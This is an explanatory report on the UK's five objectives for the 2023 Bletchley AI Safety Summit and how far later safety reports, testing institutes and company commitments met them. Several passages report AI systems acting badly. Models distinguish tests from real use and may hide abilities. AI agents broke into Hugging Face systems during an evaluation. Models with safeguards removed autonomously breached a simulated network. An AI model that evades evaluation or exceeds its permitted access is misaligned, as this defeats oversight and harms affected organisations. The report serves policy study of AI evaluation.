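# The UK government's five objectives for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and how far they were met

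## What the UK government wanted from the summit

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking in the Second World War. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union attended, along with AI companies, academics and civil society groups. It was the first summit of its kind, and others followed in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026).

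Two months before the summit, the government published five objectives. It wanted a shared understanding of the risks, a continuing international process, safety measures by companies, joint research, and a demonstration that safe AI can benefit the world. The summit's main subject was "frontier AI", the government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time.

### How the objectives came about

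Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Biden in Washington. In May he had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and a week before the announcement dozens of experts had compared the danger from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear weapons. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gave the meeting a fairly firm purpose, which was for countries, companies and researchers to "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks ...".

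A House of Lords committee had earlier suggested holding a global summit on the ethics of AI in London by the end of 2019, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). UK governments had relied on existing regulators to police the uses of AI and had avoided rules on the technology itself. ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 raised doubts about that approach. Sunak's government responded with a safety institute and a summit, but it left the development of frontier AI unregulated and did not plan to legislate. Ritchie and colleagues also point out that the UK had little leverage, because it lacked the US's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. The government therefore could not compel anyone abroad to act on its objectives for the summit.

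In August the government appointed two people to prepare for the summit, according to its *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*. Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs start-up founders, and chaired the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Jonathan Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had been the UK's "sherpa", or lead negotiator, at the G7 and G20. Clifford later told MPs why the government was in a hurry, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. He said nobody, including their developers, could predict what those models would be able to do.

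The UK government published the objectives on 4 September 2023. That week Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened formal preparations, and Black and Clifford started talks with countries and some frontier AI developers. Donelan had met civil society organisations the week before. Ministers said the objectives came from early consultation and would frame discussion at the summit, and they repeated them to Parliament two weeks later in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

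### What each objective would require

The September statement listed the objectives as unnumbered bullet points. The numbering comes from the government's own account of the summit, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which it published on 2 November.

1. Objective 1 was "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI" and of the need for action. Governments with very different interests would have to settle which dangers are real and how urgent they are. A week before the summit Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that no such understanding existed.
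2. Objective 2 was "a forward process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety", including the best ways to support national and international frameworks. At the least this needed a host and a rough date for the next meeting. A stronger reading would call for an arrangement able to survive a change of government in the countries that set it up.
3. Objective 3 was "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety". Somebody would have to specify what a developer should do, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, and developers would then have to do it. The wording leaves open who decides what is appropriate.
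4. Objective 4 was "areas for potential collaboration on AI safety research", with the evaluation of models' capabilities and new standards for governance as examples. Read literally, a list of topics would be enough. Actual collaboration takes researchers, money and access to the models.
5. Objective 5 was to "showcase" how safe development will allow people everywhere to use AI for good. Examples of useful AI are easy to find. It is harder to demonstrate the causal claim in the wording, that safety is what makes the benefits possible.

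The UK government also said that the summit would agree "practical next steps to address risks from frontier AI". These were to be further discussions on how to put risk mitigation into practice at frontier AI companies, an assessment of the most important areas for international collaboration, and a roadmap for longer-term action. This September statement was softer than the first announcement in June, because it offered more talks about how to apply safety measures, while the June announcement had spoken of agreeing them. The nearest thing to a roadmap in the Chair's Summary is a list of eight topics for future sessions, described as more ambitious policies. One is the suggestion that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. The list has no dates and does not assign the work to anyone.

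### A deliberately narrow scope

The UK government's introductory guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the leading models of the day. Because this definition is relative and sets no threshold of computing power or performance, the set of models it covers changes as the technology advances. The guide also included some "narrow" systems, built for a specific task, that might have dangerous capabilities.

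The government chose two categories of risk within that field, misuse and loss of control. Misuse covers cases where AI helps a hostile person or group, for instance to mount a biological or cyber attack or interfere with critical systems. Loss of control covers advanced systems that might not act in line with human values and intentions.

The UK government left misinformation, bias and discrimination, and the mass automation of jobs mainly to others. It did not deny that these were serious, but argued that the summit should not duplicate the work on AI's wider harms already being done by national governments, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe, the G7 and other bodies. In the UK, that work fell under a March 2023 white paper on AI regulation.

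Many of the people working on those harms rejected the argument. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter, presented in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated it. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. They objected to the summit's subject and guest list, calling it "a closed door event" that was too focused on speculation about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They were concerned about present harms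 such as dismissal by algorithm, loan decisions skewed by postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, said in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* that the original plan for the summit was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity". After feedback over the summer, the government had widened the scope a little to include risks such as misinformation on a scale that could affect democratic institutions.

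The government argued that the summit had to be small for the discussion to be useful. It planned for around 100 participants, a limit that Clifford attributed to the size of the venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. About 150 came. The day after the letter, the government published a summary of its consultations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), to show that it had listened more widely. The summary covered 24 events, held with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, at which people had raised bias, jobs and disinformation.

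Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, answered criticism of the summit's subject matter before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. Clifford said he regarded bias as a safety risk and that one roundtable had dealt with bias and social harms. That roundtable opened with a demonstration in which a language model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. Mian said the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about existential ones was "massively oversold".

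This answers the complaint about subject matter better than the complaint about exclusion. The signatories had asked for an equal seat at the table, and a consultation event is less than that. A roundtable on bias also didn't change the objectives. None of them mentions present-day harms, so the government had set itself no target on those harms. The division of labour was also open to challenge at home. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, observed that a voluntary scheme for disclosing the algorithms used by public bodies had produced only six reports in over a year, and Mian conceded that the scheme needed more work.

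Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and thought the summit a very good idea, but he shared the critics' worry about priorities. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while paying too little attention to the ordinary software flaws behind everyday data theft and disruption. He feared that hype about existential risk could misdirect effort in the same way.

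### The Bletchley Declaration

Countries agreed the summit's main text on its first day, 1 November, and the UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The 28 countries included Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia as well as the G7 members, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. It was the first major international declaration on AI safety that both China and the United States had agreed to. Sunak had invited China despite objections from some in his own party, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

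The Declaration is "not a treaty", Clifford told the committee, and creates no formal obligations beyond those of a public statement. He added that the drafters had to keep it "relatively high-level". The hedges "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, once in the key promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. The language on risks is stronger. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also called fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias critically important, which partly addressed the critics' concerns.

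The Bletchley Declaration sets out a two-part agenda for addressing the risks of frontier AI. The first part is to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific, evidence-based understanding of them that keeps up as capabilities grow. The second is for each country to build its own risk-based policies, collaborating where appropriate and accepting that national approaches may differ. The second part also includes greater transparency by developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and public-sector expertise and research.

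The Declaration's agenda covers the five objectives unevenly. It matches Objective 1 almost word for word. It also includes much of Objective 4, and the Declaration's next paragraph adds support for an international network of safety research, but the Declaration does not include the new standards that the UK had mentioned in September. For Objective 2, the agenda contains a general promise of collaboration, and the commitment to meet again in 2024 comes at the end of the Declaration.

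The agenda covers Objective 3 less fully, calling only for more transparency from companies. An earlier paragraph gives frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and mentions testing and evaluations, but it does not specify which tests a company should run or what should happen after a bad result. The UK pursued company measures mostly through separate documents, including the safety policies that developers published before the summit and a statement on safety testing from the second day. Objective 5 is not on the agenda, though the opening and closing paragraphs express hopes for the benefits of AI.

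### Three questions for judging the objectives

None of the five objectives contains a number, a deadline or the name of anyone responsible. Four of them are noun phrases with no main verb, so it is unclear whether the summit was meant to discuss, agree or achieve what they describe. Such wording is useful in diplomacy because countries that disagree on substance can still sign up to it, and it lets the host declare success early. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release from the first day, stated that the Declaration "fulfils key summit objectives", with half the programme still to come. The same release described talks still under way as "driving forward" the objectives on risk and collaboration. On 9 November ministers reviewed the results objective by objective in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit*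 (2023) and named none that the summit had missed.

Objective 1 was loose enough that people could disagree about whether it had been met. The government could point to the signed Declaration as proof of a shared understanding. Martin, who attended the summit, thought the biggest problem there was "the lack of consensus about what the challenges are", and even the Chair's Summary records a range of views on which risks should come first. Both accounts can be true, because "shared understanding" may mean agreement on a text or on priorities. The organisers' private expectations were lower still. Clifford told the committee that in the summer his team would probably have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Matthew Gill judged that the summit had achieved its aims,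 "albeit narrow ones", and distinguished its concrete announcements from the Declaration's "warm words".

A firmer test is to ask three questions about each objective. Did the parties agree to it in writing? Did anyone set up something to carry it out, such as an institution, a budget or a regular meeting? Did governments or companies then change their conduct? A written agreement is easy to reach, but it does little to guarantee the other two. Just after the summit, for example, Clark welcomed the companies' agreement to let governments test their models, but he told PoliticsHome that if a government found something dangerous, "the mechanism for acting has not been determined".

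The question about conduct is the hardest to answer because Bletchley was not the only influence on AI companies. Seven large ones had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House before the summit, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI in the same week as the summit. A company that tested its models more carefully in 2024 may have been responding to either of these, or to its customers.

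## Shared evidence on risk and joint research: the first and fourth objectives

In its account of the summit, the UK government grouped research collaboration (Objective 4) with company measures because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without its developer's permission. Research also served Objective 1, since the countries at Bletchley promised their research network partly to build a shared understanding of risk. The UK later gave both tasks to its AI safety institute, which tests models and helps run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

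### What the countries agreed about risk

The Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether "deliberate or unintentional", so the warning covers both misuse and loss of control. The signatories said they were concerned partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict.

The warning gives no probability or date, so governments could agree to it whether they thought catastrophe was a remote possibility or expected it within a few years. According to the Chair's Summary, participants recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing, but some also suggested that AI's wider effects on society might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. They did not settle which risks should come first, and noted only that work on frontier risks does not rule out work on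 existing harms.

The UK hoped that science would narrow the gap. It had published a discussion paper on frontier risks a week before the summit. All the countries attending welcomed its plan for a fuller review, the "State of the Science" report. The technology department asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it.

### The International AI Safety Report

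Bengio and the other writers have full discretion over the report's content, and they do not recommend policies. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts but cannot veto them, whereas in the UN's climate panel governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Because the report makes no recommendations, countries that disagree about regulation can support it more easily, but a government can also accept every finding without acting on any of them.

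The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. Seventy-five experts contributed, including panel members from the 28 Bletchley countries, Mexico and New Zealand. They agreed fairly well on what could go wrong, including large-scale disruption of the labour market, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and a loss of control over AI. They agreed much less on how likely these harms were. Some thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Developers had various technical methods for reducing the risks, but all had limitations. Techniques for explaining why a model produces a particular output, for example, were severely limited.

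The first full edition followed in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts and the OECD as a new member of the panel. The panel's American member came from the Department of Commerce and its Chinese member from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. After writing finished on 5 December 2024, but before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio (2025) added a note about the results at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*. He admitted that he and many other experts had until recently thought one of them, on a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach.

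In the second full edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. After the argument over priorities at Bletchley, these broader concerns were now left to other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel.

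More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, and its findings were more concrete than those of 2024. In 2025 several developers had released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using AI in their operations. Models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so testers might miss a dangerous ability before release. The writers were more reassuring about loss of control, judging that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk, although these were improving in relevant areas.

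Bengio and colleagues also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

Of the 30 countries on the 2025 panel, only the United States was absent in 2026. Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier versions of the report but had declined to sign the final one, and the reason remains unclear. The report does not depend on American support, but the country that is home to most of the leading developers had stopped backing the main product of Objective 1 a little over two years after agreeing to it.

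### A second scientific body at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly established its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members, and Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The panel's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, shortly before a UN meeting on AI governance. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

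The two bodies are similar. The UN panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its members describe much the same evidence dilemma. But they serve in a personal capacity and come from a wider range of countries, including Russia and Iran, neither of which was at Bletchley. Two of the members are American. The panel also covers a broader range of topics, including child safety, culture, human rights and the labour market. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, and therefore part of the question of chemical and biological weapons.

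Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel cites estimates that the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Governments that cannot examine a model have to rely on others' assessments of its dangers, which calls into question whether countries can share an understanding of risk.

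It is unclear whether governments will accept the UN panel's findings. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. He wrote that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance these needs.

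The panel's first thematic brief, in September 2026, tested that authority on a recent incident. That summer, AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of the agents by OpenAI. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

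The UN panel defines loss of control more broadly than Bengio and colleagues did in February, which explains the apparent contradiction between them. In February, the term meant that a system was outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The panel's definition covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and its immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Still, the February assessment drew on evidence from before December 2025, and within months the question concerned a real break-in rather than only laboratory results.

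Objective 1 passes the first two of the three tests. The countries agreed a text, and the scientific review they welcomed now has a staff and a panel and publishes regularly. A change in conduct is much harder to find. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 did so in response to their own test results, and the review's report makes no recommendations for anyone to act on. Governments also still draw different lessons from the same evidence. In their forewords to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister tied AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data, while the UK's AI minister wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity.

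### What the parties agreed about testing

The UK government announced a firmer result on research than the underlying statement supports. According to the Chair's Summary, a number of countries and the companies developing frontier AI "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. This claim is based on *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the UK government issued as chair on the second day of the summit.

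Its wording is much softer. The participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to work on testing. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in their own capacity to test models, and plan to share the results with countries where the model will be used, if they can do so safely. Tests should take place before and after deployment. But no company committed in the statement to hand over a model by a certain date, to wait for the results or to hold back a model that did badly. The Chair's Summary goes slightly further, recording that companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models.

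The participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union. Ten companies joined them: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had agreed to the Declaration the day before but was not a party to this statement, and neither were India, Brazil or any African country. The text refers to collaboration between governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which suggests that the selection was deliberate. Companies in the US and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so the arrangement left out one of the two countries that matter most, though governments understandably would not want to share tests for national security risks with a rival.

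### The institutes and their access to models

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. The US announced its own institute the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to work together on tests.

The UK institute had difficulty getting access to the models. Politico reported that same month that most of the leading developers had still not let it test their models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies might have to satisfy a different tester in every country. The Bletchley statement did little to help the institute because it gave no government the right to demand access.

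The position improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The British and American teams then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them, and published their findings. This was the first clear case of the kind of testing the Chair's Summary had announced a year earlier, and it depended on voluntary agreements with individual companies.

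By the end of 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, as it was by then called, had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. In the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), ministers described its testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body and said it was helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems came into wide use. This is the government's assessment of its own institute, but the number of systems studied points to a working relationship with developers that did not exist in early 2024.

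At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing statement signed another, on linking their institutes. The network they formed first met in San Francisco that November, with Kenya among its members. Its first joint exercise used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download, so the testers did not need access to unreleased models. Later exercises compared results across languages and looked at AI agents. The main purpose was to improve testing methods, for instance by finding out why teams running similar tests got different results. This was the kind of research collaboration described in Objective 4, but it did little to help governments judge whether a forthcoming model was dangerous.

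The institutes have also changed their names and, to some extent, their focus. In February 2025 the UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons development and cyber attacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This dropped part of the original plan, since the UK had promised at Bletchley that the institute would explore the whole range of risks, "from social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the network dropped "safety" from its name at the end of that year. Testing for dangerous capabilities continued through all these changes, probably because it suits a national security agenda as well as a safety one.

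### What a state tester can now do

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, shows how far this kind of testing has come. The institute tested the two OpenAI models on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. This range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network whose design had been through a security review, and the institute had not planted any route into it. To succeed, a model had to find a way in and exploit it without human help.

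GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The control, an earlier model called GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

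In April 2026, the AI Security Institute had reported results from an easier range, a simulated attack in 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, while the next best model completed an average of 16 steps. Only eight months later, two models were reliably breaking into a much harder network.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the version that the public can use. Nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the models a head start. Still, a successful break-in is stronger evidence than a failure would have been, because a model that recognises a test may hide an ability but cannot carry out a break-in that is beyond it.

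The test also shows what governments gain from cooperation with developers. Outsiders normally cannot remove a commercial model's safeguards, and with these in place the institute would have measured how well OpenAI blocks requests rather than what the model can do. The findings were also useful to other parts of government. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. However, the public learned of the results only after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

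### The missing standards

Objective 4 also covered new standards. According to the Chair's Summary, participants agreed on the need for common international safety standards that could be measured scientifically. Under the testing statement, governments would work towards shared methods but would develop shared standards only "in due course".

The institutes' network has made some progress on methods, mainly through its joint exercises. It has not produced a common standard for which tests a frontier model should undergo or what result would make it too dangerous to release. In July 2026 the UN panel still considered evaluation methods underdeveloped and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". It listed the network among the forums it called partial and ad hoc. Companies set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks, and state testers who find a dangerous ability have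 no agreed international threshold to judge it against.

The record on Objective 4 is therefore almost the reverse of that on Objective 1. The written agreement was weak, but it led to institutes with real technical skill, and some of the largest developers began giving them access to unreleased models. The governments have yet to agree on what should happen when one of those models fails.

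## Safety measures at AI companies: the third objective

Government testers may find a dangerous ability in a model, but the developer decides whether to release it. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments asked developers for little beyond transparency. The detail on Objective 3 was in the UK government's list of good practices and the safety policies of seven AI companies, all published on 27 October 2023, five days before the summit.

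### The UK's list and the companies' policies

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) covers nine areas. It suggests that companies test their models and try to make them misbehave ("red teaming"), share information with governments, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and give outsiders a way to report flaws. It also suggests that they label AI-generated material, research the risks of AI, monitor misuse, and remove training data likely to give a model dangerous abilities. Many leading companies had already promised six of these measures in July 2023.

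The most ambitious area was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company assesses a model's risks before developing and releasing it, and sets thresholds in advance for how much risk would be too much. The company specifies the safeguards each threshold requires, prepares to pause if a model reaches a threshold before those safeguards are in place, and tells the government when a model reaches one. Thresholds should be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. The government admitted that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to detect every risk, and recommended setting thresholds cautiously low.

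None of this was compulsory. The government called the list a "potential menu" and said that companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them, so in practice it left them to decide which measures were "appropriate".

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their policies at the UK government's request. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* compared all but Inflection's policies with the government's list of best practices. The study, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was by 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist. They broke the list into 42 practices and gave up to two points for each. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

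Only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still writing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data, or of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case. All six met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", so Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded it too loosely.

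These scores measure how closely each policy matched the government's list, so their value depends on the quality of the list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, was more critical. Its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) said that none of the policies was "close to adequate", though some were much better than others, and that the government should have asked for independent risk assessments. The list did mention outside evaluators and audits, but a company could leave them out.

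### What the companies promised in Seoul

Companies made firmer promises at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, names 16 signatories. They included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu AI. Each company undertook to:

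1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close its models come to them;
3. explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep the risks within those thresholds;
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy" the model at all if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough;
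5. publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The UK's list had only suggested preparing to pause, whereas the Seoul text contained a promise to stop and a deadline for publication. But each company would still choose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decide whether a model had crossed them. It could withhold details that were too commercially sensitive, and it could change its approach if it publicly explained why. On the summit's last day, governments separately set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields.

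Ritchie and colleagues note that the Seoul commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. For these three companies, the commitments mostly put existing practice into a common form. Companies that had no framework had more to do to meet them.

### How many companies complied

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the 16 companies just after the deadline of 10 February 2025 and reported in its Seoul Commitment Tracker that ten had not fully kept the promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the tracker's breakdown as six companies fully compliant, four partly compliant and six non-compliant.

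Later counts cover 20 companies, because Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined after the summit, and they record only whether each company has published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, showed 12 published frameworks in late 2025. Ten of these came from the original 16 signatories. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) reported that the other eight companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had broken their promise. IBM and Samsung are among the eight, although IBM had summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices.

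The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. The 2026 index covers only nine leading developers, seven of which had signed the commitments. Two of the seven, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework in June 2026. The index also records that DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed.

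Publishing a framework was only part of what the companies had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the contents of the 12 frameworks. All 12 described safeguards for releasing models, but only nine, excluding those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which are central to the Seoul text. Nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

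The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research non-profit SaferAI. It grades the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

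Nuclear power is a demanding standard for an industry as young as AI, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not doing what a competitor already did. The gap was widest in governance, where seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

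The companies also did badly on a point the UK had stressed in 2023, that observers should be able to agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause.

SaferAI graded the companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Anthropic's framework did affect a release in May 2025, though other cases are less encouraging. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company launched its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger security and better protection against misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

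### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for all major new models that went beyond the state of the art. Three weeks after the release, Google published a short document on how it had built and tested the model. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller report would follow when the model left its preview stage.

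Google published a 17-page document on 28 April. According to TIME, the company concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and other outside experts, but the institute received it only after the public release.

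The Seoul text does not settle the dispute. The companies promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but the text gives no deadline. They agreed to consider tests by their home governments "as appropriate", and Google's home government is American. The lawmakers had a stronger case on openness, because the signatories had also promised to explain what part, if any, governments play in assessing their models. Google did not say in its April document whether the UK institute had tested Gemini. Giving the institute access after release also fell short of the pre-release testing the UK had announced at Bletchley.

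### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic, which had published the first safety framework of this kind in 2023, made a more fundamental change in February 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops alone falls behind while its rivals continue and the danger remains. METR's policy director saw the change as further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He feared that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when anyone had to act.

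The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, and some companies made their restraint depend on what competitors do. This reasoning has some merit, since one company's pause might achieve little. But the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high contains no exception for competition, which was the most likely reason for a company to want to break it.

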